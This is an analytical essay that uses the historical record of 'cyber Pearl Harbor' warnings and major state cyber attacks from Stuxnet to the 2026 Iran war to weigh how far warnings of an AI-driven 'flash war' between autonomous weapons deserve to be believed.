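# Cyber Pearl Harbor warnings as a precedent for flash war warnings

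## The two warnings and the argument that links them

A cyber Pearl Harbor is a predicted surprise attack through computer networks that would cause physical destruction, kill people and paralyse a country. The name refers to Japan's attack on the US naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941, which killed about 2,400 Americans and brought the United States into the Second World War. American officials and security experts have warned of such a cyberattack since 1991. Since then, they have mostly seen espionage, sabotage and limited disruption.

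A flash war is a conflict that starts or escalates because automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. These systems are mainly autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A conflict escalates when its intensity or scope increases past a threshold that at least one side considers significant, as when a naval standoff turns into gunfire. One safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, which means a person must approve each use of force. People who fear a flash war expect armed forces to drop that safeguard because it is slow.

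A cyber Pearl Harbor would be a deliberate attack, whereas a flash war could grow out of a clash that no government wanted. Even so, if experts spent decades predicting a technological catastrophe that never happened, perhaps those who now warn of a flash war should be believed less. How much less, if at all, depends on why the first catastrophe never happened.

### From Schwartau to Panetta

Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, coined the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" while testifying before Congress in 1991. That year he also published *Terminal Compromise*, a novel in which terrorists use 1980s technology to attack the United States by computer; the 2001 edition was titled *Pearl Harbor Dot Com*. Robert Steele, a former intelligence officer, wrote in a blurb for one of Schwartau's books that the testimony had led the White House to set up a task force on critical infrastructure,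 the power, water, transport, finance and communications systems a country runs on. The blurb is weak evidence that the testimony had this effect, but it suggests what the phrase's admirers thought it had achieved.

By the end of the 1990s, senators were using the Pearl Harbor comparison too. At a U.S. Senate hearing during the 105th Congress (1997–1998), one speaker recalled what the hacker group L0pht had told the senators: with enough resources, a few skilled people could shut down communications and utilities and unsettle financial markets. The computer security expert Peter Neumann had agreed that massive coordinated attacks were possible, and thought it might take "a Chernobyl-scale event" before people paid attention. The speaker concluded that the country could not wait for "an electronic Pearl Harbor or Oklahoma City". Of these three disasters, only Pearl Harbor was a surprise attack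 by another state. Chernobyl was an accident, and Oklahoma City was a domestic bombing.

Much of the later dispute over cyber Pearl Harbor warnings already appears in a sceptical 1998 article, *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, in Issues in Science and Technology. The article described the standard scenario of nationwide blackouts, dead telephones, unresponsive emergency services and untraceable attackers. It called the government's evidence "shaky at best" and objected that none of the scenarios had yet happened.

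The best-known version came from Leon Panetta, then US Secretary of Defense. He had already used the phrase many times, including before Congress, as Garamone (2012) noted in *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense*. On 11 October 2012 he explained what he meant by it in a speech to business executives in New York. The speech, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012), began with recent events, including a virus that had wiped more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company. Panetta then said that the government knew of "specific instances" in which intruders had got into the control systems of American infrastructure. With such access, he said, an aggressor could derail passenger trains or trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities, or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country.

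In his worst case, attackers would strike several pieces of infrastructure at once, disable military systems and communications, and time all of it to coincide with a physical attack. He said such strikes could together amount to a cyber Pearl Harbor, an attack that would cause "physical destruction and the loss ..." and "paralyze and shock the nation".

Panetta asked his listeners to help move a cybersecurity bill that had stalled in Congress. He called the present "a pre-9/11 moment", described new rules of engagement for operations in cyberspace and mentioned that his department was spending more than $3 billion a year on the problem. All this explains why he chose the most frightening version of the warning, but it doesn't make the warning wrong. The speech seems to have had lasting effects. Stone, in *How Leon Panetta’s ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ warning shaped Cyber Command*, credits it with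 helping to form American strategy and the mission of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, which was then only three years old. The military took the comparison seriously enough to study it. A collection of essays on cyber analogies from the Naval Postgraduate School includes one chapter on the cyber Pearl Harbor and another that looks at it from the attacker's side.

### Three tests

Panetta's wording is specific enough to score real events against. It gives three tests, and an event has to pass all of them.

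1. Physical destruction. Something in the physical world has to break. Panetta described the 30,000 wiped computers as "virtually destroyed", yet he cited them as a sign that "still more destructive scenarios" might follow. On his own usage, then, ruined data and useless office computers fall short. A derailed train would count.
2. Loss of life. People have to die because of the attack. Panetta's examples are direct ones, such as poisoned water. He did not discuss deaths at one remove, as when a patient dies because a hospital's computers are down. It seems fair to count such deaths where somebody can trace them to the attack, and to keep them apart from the direct kind.
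3. National paralysis. The country as a whole has to stop working in some important respect. Panetta spoke of the power grid going down "across large parts of the country", so trouble at one company or in one city is too small. He gave no minimum duration, which leaves room for argument about short nationwide disruptions.

A cyber Pearl Harbor must also be an attack, a condition Panetta took for granted. An accident does not qualify, even if it wrecks equipment and kills people. He mentioned two further effects, shock and a "profound sense of vulnerability", but these are poor tests because a harmless attack or a run of bad luck can also produce them.

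The tests have one serious weakness for checking a forecast. Panetta set no date, named no attacker, and said throughout only what "could" happen. Such a prediction can come true at any time, so a day without an attack does not refute it.

### How the phrase was used, 1991 to 2016

In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton (2019) of the University of Utah studied such warnings in the American public debate on cyber security, from the first appearance of the phrase in 1991 until just before the Russian operations against the 2016 presidential election. They used rhetorical analysis, which examines how speakers use an image to persuade, and content analysis, which sorts texts into categories to find patterns.

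They found that the phrase stayed in use throughout and its meaning hardly changed. It stood for catastrophic physical effects, usually from attacks on critical infrastructure. Government officials issued most of the warnings, and news media repeated them without question. The warnings were often vague about who would carry out such an attack and often lacked supporting evidence.

The most useful of these results is that the phrase kept a stable meaning, so Panetta's three tests also work reasonably well for the warnings of the 1990s. If its meaning had shifted, say from blackouts in 1991 to stolen emails in 2015, nobody could fairly compare the early predictions with what happened later.

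The finding about missing evidence needs more care because officials who warn of foreign hackers often rely on secret intelligence. Panetta, for example, said there were "specific instances" but gave no details. An outsider cannot tell from the public record whether such a claim had a good basis, a poor one or none. An analysis of rhetoric can establish that people made the predictions, how they phrased them and who repeated them, but not how likely the event was.

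Lawson and Middleton themselves drew a stronger conclusion in a commentary for C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet. They called the continued use of such scenarios "a dangerous distraction" and noted that Panetta was still issuing his warning. They argued that Americans' attention to power grids had helped blind them to the Russian operations of 2016, which looked nothing like Pearl Harbor. They quoted James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who compared the defence of critical infrastructure to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. They also recalled that the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, had told Congress only months before the Russian operations that a "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. This part of their case relies on hindsight. A country can protect its power stations and its elections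 at the same time, and Lawson and Middleton, who object to the Pearl Harbor image, agree that protecting infrastructure is an important priority.

### November 2026

The image returned in November 2026, after at least eight American systems failed between 12 and 17 November, according to The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026). Microsoft 365, which provides email and office software to millions of people, went down for nearly 24 hours. On the afternoon of Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted flights nationwide, citing "a technical problem" in *Nationwide Ground Stop*. The halt lasted more than four hours, the longest since 11 September 2001 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*), and delayed more than 10,000 flights (Konkel, 2026,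 *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop*). Customers of several large banks could not reach their money. Apple's iCloud also failed, as did the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service.

Many people assumed the failures were an attack. The cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth said that hundreds had messaged her to ask whether the world was ending. On 18 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the country was under "systemic attack" and said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" that the failures were connected. No affected company or agency had called its own failure an attack either.

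Lichtenberg collected the causes they gave, which were mundane. Microsoft blamed a bug introduced by a July update to its gateway servers. Apple blamed a faulty internal update, the NSA "routine maintenance", and Chase a "technical issue". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said a contractor had been replacing copper wiring with fibre when the air traffic network failed. Berger and Rose identified the contractor as L3Harris in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026). Sources told CBS News that an update to the network had set off a reboot and then a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

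AI models now find software flaws much faster than people did, and attackers have similar models, so organisations hurry to install patches, the small updates that close such flaws. Microsoft's monthly update for October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with patching. A hurried patch can break the system it is meant to protect. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini (2026), for *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched patches had played a part in the NSA and bank outages. Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told members of Congress much the same, but that account rests on three unnamed people who spoke to *The Washington Sun*. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed the *Sun*'s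 report.

The link to AI is fairly good for the NSA and the banks but missing for the FAA, where the reported cause is a wiring job. Microsoft's case is less clear. Adam Segal, who directs the cyber policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the outage came from patching a vulnerability, while Microsoft attributed it to its July update. Both could be right if that update was itself a security fix. Otherwise, Microsoft's account is the more specific of the two.

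Segal spoke on 2 December in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026). He distinguished the outages from a series of break-ins at American agencies in the same period, apparently including the FBI and the CIA. Some of the intruders seemed to be after data, he said, and so far they did not seem to be trying to disable critical infrastructure. But he allowed that Iranian hackers might be behind some of the attacks and would probably be more interested in disruption.

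Others raised the alarm in different words. Perlroth spoke of a "vulnpocalypse". Senators Cantwell and Rounds told the Director of National Intelligence in a letter of 17 November that American defences "are not keeping pace" with AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told two House subcommittees to prepare for a "coming storm" (Leiserson, 2026). In June, before the outages, an alliance of intelligence agencies had already warned that AI models able to overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, 2026).

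The November outages do not come close to meeting Panetta's tests. Nobody has identified an attacker, and the reported harm is cancelled flights, missing email and locked bank accounts. The ground stop was nationwide but ended the same evening. The meaning of "Pearl Harbor" in these warnings may have changed. Up to 2016 it stood for derailed trains and cities without power. The examples in the senators' letter are flaws in widely used web software, unauthorised AI agents in customers' bank accounts, data breaches in Japan, and a Chinese model that tried to connect to a server in China. These are serious, but none of them is physical destruction. If "AI Pearl Harbor" comes to cover such events, the prediction will be much easier to fulfil and much less informative.

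### The flash war warning

Jeff Collins, who runs an IT company, told Forlini that AI finds vulnerabilities "at machine speed" while testing remains "stuck at human speed". The flash war warning concerns the same mismatch in weapons. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, set it out in 2016 in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. His 2018 book *Army of None* brought it to a wide readership. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made a similar case in "Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability", published in the journal *Survival* in 2017. The model is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices suddenly fell and recovered as trading algorithms reacted to each other. In a flash war, two hostile forces would face each other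 in a crisis, each with autonomous weapons whose programming the other side had never seen. One system would mistake a movement or a sensor error for an attack and respond, the opposing system would respond to that, and the shooting would spread before a commander on either side understood what had started it. A stock exchange can suspend trading, but no outside authority can halt two armies in the same way. In September 2026, Biddle wrote in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that a real danger of this general kind had already arisen between two nuclear powers. The term "flash war" applies only where automated systems react to each other too fast for people to step in, so it would not cover every war that AI helps to start.

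### The argument by analogy

The case for discounting the flash war warning because of the cyber record has five steps.

1. Officials and experts repeatedly predicted a catastrophic cyber attack.
2. The catastrophe did not come.
3. The reason is structural: the restraint comes from lasting features of the technology and of states' incentives, not from passing circumstances.
4. The same structure governs autonomous weapons.
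5. So warnings of a flash war deserve a discount.

Discounting a warning means treating the event as less likely than the people who issue it suggest, and perhaps spending less on preventing the event. It does not mean ignoring the warning, and the five steps do not determine how large the discount should be.

Different people have argued for different parts. Lawson and Middleton documented step 1, and in their commentary they also asserted step 2, writing that the real world had continued to defy the predictions. *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary by Tom Johansmeyer for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, comes closest to the complete argument, but it compares the fear of cyber war with the fear of AI in cyber security and does not discuss autonomous weapons.

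Johansmeyer's history starts in 1993, when John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation announced that cyberwar was coming. By his account, the idea went largely unchallenged for almost twenty years, until the political scientist Thomas Rid replied that cyber war had never happened, was not happening and probably never would. Erik Gartzke, also a political scientist, added that a cyber war would break out only if a foreign power believed it could stand up to the conventional military strength of the United States. The public still feared cyber war. Johansmeyer sees the fear of AI following the same course, with the same talk of arms races and the same reliance on words such as "could" and "may". He warns that such a fear may take decades to undo once established, and that it could cause needless escalation if governments respond with deterrence. He asks policymakers to pause.

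Much of this argument is about how people phrase their warnings, and that part proves less than it seems to. Anybody who warns of something that has never happened has to say "could", whether or not the danger is real. Two warnings can sound alike even if the technologies behind them have little in common. Johansmeyer also thought AI was unlikely to make a cyber catastrophe more realistic. That judgement looks less secure now than it did in early 2025, because AI has since begun to find flaws faster than banks and government agencies can safely repair them.

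Gartzke's remark is more useful, because it gives the kind of reason step 3 needs. A state that crippled the American power grid would have to expect an ordinary war with the United States, and few states want one. That restraint does not depend on the quality of software, so it could last. Step 4 requires more, because fear of the war that would follow restrains a government that is deciding whether to attack. For the restraint to cover a flash war too, it would have to influence governments earlier, when they choose which weapons to deploy and how much freedom to give them, or be present in some form in the machines themselves. Neither Gartzke's remark nor Johansmeyer's comparison addresses either possibility.

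Steps 3 and 4 also make this argument more than a complaint that experts have raised false alarms. Without step 3, the quiet years might be due to luck or to conditions that are now ending, and without step 4, they are evidence only about a different technology. People who disagree about the flash war warning mostly disagree about one of these two steps. Some accept all five steps. Others reject step 3 because they think cyber attacks stayed limited for reasons that may not last. A third group rejects step 4 because they think autonomous weapons are a different kind of thing, whatever restrained cyber attacks.

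## What cyber attacks have done since 1991

Researchers have recorded thousands of cyber operations with political motives or targets. Most stole information. A few broke machines or cut off electricity, and one caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide. None passes all three of Panetta's tests, though several pass one or come close.

### What the databases count

The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset (DCID), by the political scientists Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and colleagues, covers operations by one state against a rival state. "Dyadic" means that it records pairs of countries, such as Iran and Israel. It leaves out crime and attacks by independent groups, and it counts a whole operation as one incident even if the operation involved many separate intrusions. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the team described version 2.0, which contains 433 incidents from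 2000 to 2020. They fall into three types:

- Espionage makes up 61 percent.
- Disruption makes up 28 percent. This means cheap harassment, such as flooding a website with traffic until it fails.
- Degradation makes up 10.7 percent. It damages or destroys some part of the target's networks or operations.

The team also rates severity from one, for probing alone, to ten, for directly causing mass death. A few incidents score five or six, and none scores higher.

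*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019), a Cato Institute paper, used an older version of the dataset with 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. It found that 89 of these, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defaced websites. Most of the others were American counterattacks on Russian and Chinese hackers who kept returning. The paper's PDF edition also gives 89 as the number of disruptions, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. Valeriano and Jensen found that victims seldom escalated. They usually responded at the same level or lower, or turned to sanctions and indictments.

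The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a project led by the University of Heidelberg, has broader criteria. It includes attacks by states, by groups with political goals, and on political targets or critical infrastructure, whoever the attacker is. According to its codebook, EuRepoC (2023), a foiled attack counts only if the intruders got into the network. EuRepoC's *The Cyber Threat Landscape* listed 4,817 incidents and 591 responses, such as official protests and sanctions, at the start of October 2026. Even if every response concerned a different incident, about seven incidents in eight would have had no response.

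EuRepoC's intensity score has five parts: data theft, disruption, control of the system, the reach of any physical effects, and their duration. Coders give each part up to two points, then multiply the sum by 1.5 if the attack widely disrupts services that a society depends on, so the maximum is 15. The average over all incidents is 2.7, and the highest score among those added in August and September 2026 was 6. The score doesn't count deaths, so an attack that poisoned a town's water could score the same as one that shut the waterworks for two days.

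*Cyber Conflict Briefing* (Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues, 2026) reported 162 new operations for the second quarter of 2026. Data theft occurred in 62 percent of them and disruption in 36 percent; an operation can involve both. A third database, kept by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, includes ordinary crime and is much bigger, with 13,327 events from 2014 to 2023. Theft of information is the most common type in that database too, although disruptive attacks jumped in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, and fell back the year after. The three projects count different things, so their agreement is some evidence that the broad pattern is real.

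### What they miss

A database of cyber attacks can include only those that somebody noticed and made public. Chatham House (2023) quotes the political scientist Lucas Kello, who doubts that researchers in any other field of security "know so little about so much activity". The gaps are probably not random, because security companies, many of them American, publish much more about Russian and Chinese hackers than about American ones. An intruder who waits quietly in a power company's network may also not appear in any database. This kind of preparation is called pre-positioning, and the best-known example is the Chinese campaign Volt Typhoon.

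These gaps make some findings much weaker than others. The data probably understate the share of espionage, since successful spying stays secret, and almost certainly understate the number of American operations. But a government could hardly hide a national blackout or hundreds of deaths, so the finding that no cyber Pearl Harbor has occurred does not depend on complete data. At most, a smaller attack may have been mistaken for an accident.

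Comparisons over time are even less reliable. Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath (2025), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, attribute part of the higher activity recorded since early 2023 to a change in their own rules, which EuRepoC widened in March 2023 to include more attacks on critical infrastructure. For the worst attacks, it is better to look at individual cases.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was the first publicly known cyber attack by states to destroy machinery. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at very high speed. The plant's control network had no connection to the internet, so Stuxnet had to travel on USB sticks and infected laptops. Once it found the right industrial controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges until they failed. Meanwhile, it played back normal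 readings so that the operators could not see what was wrong.

After Stuxnet attacked the Natanz enrichment plant, Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed, and production recovered within months. Nobody is known to have died. Stuxnet also spread beyond Natanz to about 100,000 computers, but did them almost no harm because its makers had carefully designed it to act only on a particular arrangement of equipment. NotPetya's makers later took far less care to limit the damage.

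Experts and journalists attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has formally admitted it. Iran did not respond with military force. From late 2011 Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, and in 2012 they wiped the computers at the Saudi state oil company that Panetta mentioned in his speech. Many analysts see these attacks as revenge for Stuxnet, though Iran had other grievances at the time, especially sanctions.

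### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western and central Ukraine. They had broken into three regional electricity companies months earlier through emails with infected attachments. That day, they took over the operators' computers and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations while the staff watched the cursors move. They also wiped computers, ruined the software of some communication devices and jammed a call centre with fake calls so customers could not report the outage.

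Engineers restored power within one to six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Older equipment helped, because a grid that still has manual switches is easier to restart. The companies had to work without much of their automation for months.

A second attack followed on 17 December 2016 at a transmission substation near Kyiv. This time a program sent the commands to the breakers without a person operating the controls. The attack cut off about a fifth of the capital's electricity consumption for roughly an hour. The American security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable devices that protect the equipment from dangerous currents, but the attempt failed. If it had worked, engineers who restored the power in a hurry might have damaged the lines or transformers, and the outage could have lasted much longer.

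Ukraine and the United States blamed the blackouts on Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas since 2014, and there is no sign that either blackout changed the course of that war. The United States responded in 2020 with criminal charges against six Russian officers.

Sandworm showed that hackers could black out part of a country, as Panetta had warned, but not that anybody could keep the lights off.

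### NotPetya

NotPetya, also the work of Sandworm, did more economic damage than any other cyber attack on record. In June 2017 the hackers hid it in an update for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that most companies used to file their taxes. It then spread by itself through company networks, partly with a tool that had leaked from the NSA. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying was useless because nobody could unlock the files.

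The NotPetya malware hit Ukrainian banks, ministries, airports, hospitals and power companies on the eve of a national holiday. Staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. A senior Ukrainian official estimated that it had wiped a tenth of all computers in the country.

NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine because it could infect any firm whose office there was connected to its network elsewhere. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost the use of nearly all its computers, and lorries queued outside ports on several continents. The American drug maker Merck estimated its losses at about $870 million, and FedEx estimated its losses at $400 million. Even the Russian oil company Rosneft reported an attack. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

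It is uncertain how much of this the attackers intended. They chose to get in through a Ukrainian product, which suggests a Ukrainian target. But they were probably reckless, because they gave the program no way to detect where it was running and no limit on how far it could spread, and they must have known that foreign companies used the same software.

The United States and Britain did not blame the Russian military until February 2018, eight months after the attack, and American sanctions followed in March. Merck's insurers argued that they did not have to pay because the attack was an act of war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023.

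This attack came closer to paralyzing a country than any other before 2022. It involved no bombs and broke no machines, and nobody has confirmed a death from it.

### Viasat and the war in Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers disabled part of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. The Ukrainian military was among the service's users. The hackers entered through a badly configured remote-access system, reached the network that manages customers' modems, and sent the modems a command that overwrote their memory.

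Tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working. In Germany, operators lost their remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept turning. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. A Ukrainian official at first called the attack a huge loss for communications in the opening days of the war, but later said that the army had backup communications. In May the European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia.

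The Viasat attack was part of a large campaign. Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive attacks on Ukrainian organisations in roughly the first six weeks of the invasion. In October 2022, according to the security company Mandiant, Sandworm caused another power cut while Russian missiles were striking power plants. In December 2023 hackers wiped the core systems of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. About 24 million subscribers lost service, some for several days, and air-raid warnings failed in some places.

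The Kyivstar attack comes closest of any on record to meeting Panetta's third test. More than half the country could not use its phones during a war, but people switched to other networks and Wi-Fi, and the army kept fighting.

Small Wars Journal (2026) compared cyber operations in the war in Ukraine with those between Israel and Hamas and between Israel and Iran, and found no meaningful effect on the battlefield in any of them. That may slightly understate the effect of the Viasat hack. But missiles have done far more damage to Ukraine's electricity supply than hackers have, and a state that is already firing missiles has less need for a cyber Pearl Harbor.

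### Near misses and deaths at one remove

The known cyber attack that might most easily have killed many people used a program called Triton, which was found in 2017 in the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The system shuts the plant down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous, so an attacker who controls it could let an explosion happen. The intruders apparently triggered a shutdown by mistake, which is how the staff discovered them. The US Treasury later sanctioned a Russian state research institute for building the program.

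In April 2025, hackers with links to Russia opened a gate at a dam in western Norway, and water ran out for several hours before anyone noticed. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) cites the incident as a sign that hackers could turn an intrusion into physical effects, and counts no casualties. Nothing broke, so the attack does not count as destructive, but it shows that a very simple intrusion can release a lot of water.

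Deaths from cyber attacks are hardest to count when hackers attack hospitals or their suppliers. In June 2024 criminals seeking money locked the systems of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later King's College Hospital said that the long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death. There are probably other deaths from cyber attacks that nobody has traced.

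### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and hard frost, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that handles such incidents, compares the attacks to arson.

At the wind and solar farms, the intruders came in through devices that combined a firewall with remote access and did not require a second proof of identity. Many of the controllers behind them still had their factory passwords. The intruders loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted files from others. At least some of this ran automatically. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity. CERT Polska calculated that even losing all 30 would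 not have endangered the Polish grid. At the heating plant, where intruders had been looking around since the spring, security software stopped the program meant to wipe the computers.

For several months the attack seemed to have mostly failed, and Rottinger and colleagues described it in February as "successfully thwarted". In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed that the hackers had also reached a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. There they shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's water. The operators reacted quickly and the heating stayed on. The hackers had come in through a private mobile data network, a route that CERT Polska had never seen used in a real attack. The case shows that the first public account of a cyber attack can leave out its most serious part.

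Investigators disagree about who did it. CERT Polska blamed a group with links to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Sandworm or hackers close to it (The Hacker News, 2026). Both attributions link the attack to Russia. Poland, a NATO member, investigated and published its findings but did not respond with force.

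This attack matters mainly as an attempt to damage the energy supply of a country at peace in the middle of winter, the sort of attack Panetta described. It only ruined controllers and caused a short stop at one plant.

### Caracas, January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. President Trump said afterwards that the city's lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped to prepare the way. In Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), former officials and security experts said that the outage looked like a military cyber operation. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* relayed a New York Times report in which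 unnamed officials said that cyber attacks had cut the power and disrupted air defence radars.

Physical damage to substations is a simpler explanation for at least part of the blackout. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes videos and photographs of three substations with bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment. The experts who looked at them thought this damage alone could explain the outages. One asked why anyone who shoots up a substation would also need a cyber attack.

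Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, told CyberScoop that her colleagues in the country had seen no general blackout. Power came back within minutes in a few areas, which fits a cyber attack, but stayed off for a couple of hours in others, which fits broken equipment. The outages may therefore have had both causes. Earl Shockley, a former power-grid engineer, described a sequence in which attackers first shut down radars and power to blind the defenders, then do physical damage so the grid cannot recover quickly.

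Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed a cyber attack on the grid when CyberScoop published its account. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* notes that the raid succeeded even though outsiders cannot tell what the cyber operation contributed. On the evidence so far, hackers probably supported the Caracas raid, but it is weak evidence that hackers can black out a capital on their own.

### The war with Iran

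Cyber operations in the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran were less dramatic than some people had expected. The Atlantic Council's *What the Israel-Iran conflict revealed about wartime cyber operations* (2025) found that their impact was "markedly limited", despite attacks on financial institutions.

A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Two days later, General Caine said that space and cyber operations had disrupted Iranian communications. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, took this as evidence that cyber operations help an attacker who has prepared well, but only briefly once fighting starts. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* was more cautious and called early reporting "at best speculative".

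Iran's most damaging known reply came on 11 March, when a group called Handala wiped nearly 80,000 computers at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, and stole 50 terabytes of data. According to The Cipher Brief, the attack reduced the company's earnings and affected emergency responders across Maryland. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* acknowledged the harm to medical supply chains but called such operations unlikely to change the course of the war.

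For the first quarter of 2026, EuRepoC found no measurable rise in cyber operations against the United States, though the war had started only a month before the quarter ended. In the second quarter, Zettl-Schabath and colleagues found more attacks on American critical infrastructure. Iran topped their list of attributed attackers for the first time, with 13 incidents.

Water systems became a particular worry. In June Handala stole customer data from a Californian water utility and said it could have cut off the water but had decided not to. Experts found no evidence that it had reached the equipment that runs the supply. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, described a further series of attacks in August as having taken months to prepare. SentinelOne, a security company, reported in *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape* that Iranian hackers have caused real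 disruption through industrial controllers that owners left open to the internet, but cautioned that a picture of a control screen does not prove that anybody changed what the machinery did. This caution is more credible because a company that sells protection against hackers has no obvious reason to play them down.

The threat of Iranian hacking continued after the heaviest fighting ended. American officials said they expected the hacking to continue after a peace deal (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say*). In August Iran threatened more hacking and cuts to the global internet if American strikes resumed (Combs, 2026, *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*). The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, later said that Iran had attacked American infrastructure since the start of the war, but he did not link Iran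 to a series of major technological outages across the country (The Jerusalem Post, *Homeland Security chief*).

In 2026, Iran had as strong a motive for a cyber Pearl Harbor as any state has had. It was being bombed, it had capable hackers, and it no longer had to fear starting a war with the United States because the war had already begun. Yet it only wiped computers and harassed water companies. The public evidence does not show whether Iran was unable to do more or held back for fear of heavier bombing.

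### The scores

| Attack | Physical destruction | Loss of life | National paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Yes, about 1,000 centrifuges | None known | No |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | No, apart from ruined device software | None known | No, 225,000 customers for up to six hours |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | No | None known | No, part of Kyiv for an hour |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No, data and computers only | None confirmed | Partly, in Ukraine |
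| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | No, the plant shut down safely | None | No |
| Viasat, 2022 | No, unusable modems | None traced | No |
| Ukrainian grid, October 2022 | None known from the cyber attack | None traced | No |
| Kyivstar, Ukraine, 2023 | No | None traced | Partly, phones only |
| Synnovis, London, 2024 | No | One, at one remove | No |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | No, an open gate | None | No |
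| Polish energy system, 2025 | Borderline, ruined controllers | None known | No |
| Caracas, 2026 | Yes, but from gunfire and explosives | None traced to the cyber part | No |
| Stryker, 2026 | No, wiped computers | None traced | No |
| American water systems, 2026 | Not established | None traced | No |

Stuxnet is the only one of these attacks that clearly caused physical destruction, and the damage was limited to a single plant. NotPetya and the attack on Kyivstar had effects across a country but left machinery intact. No attack combined physical destruction with national reach, and none is confirmed to have directly killed anyone.

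The borderline scores depend on how strictly one reads Panetta. Counting the Polish controllers as physical destruction would be generous, because ruined computers don't qualify under Panetta's own usage. The case for counting them is that a controller that will never start again is in one sense broken and has to be replaced on site. Even on the most generous reading of every score, no row has three passes.

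### More intense attacks, but no new wars

Attacks within cyberspace have become more intense, but they have not set off armed conflict between states. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) see two decades of growing aggression, "acting like a ratchet, not a pendulum", but find that no state had answered another state's cyber attack with conventional weapons.

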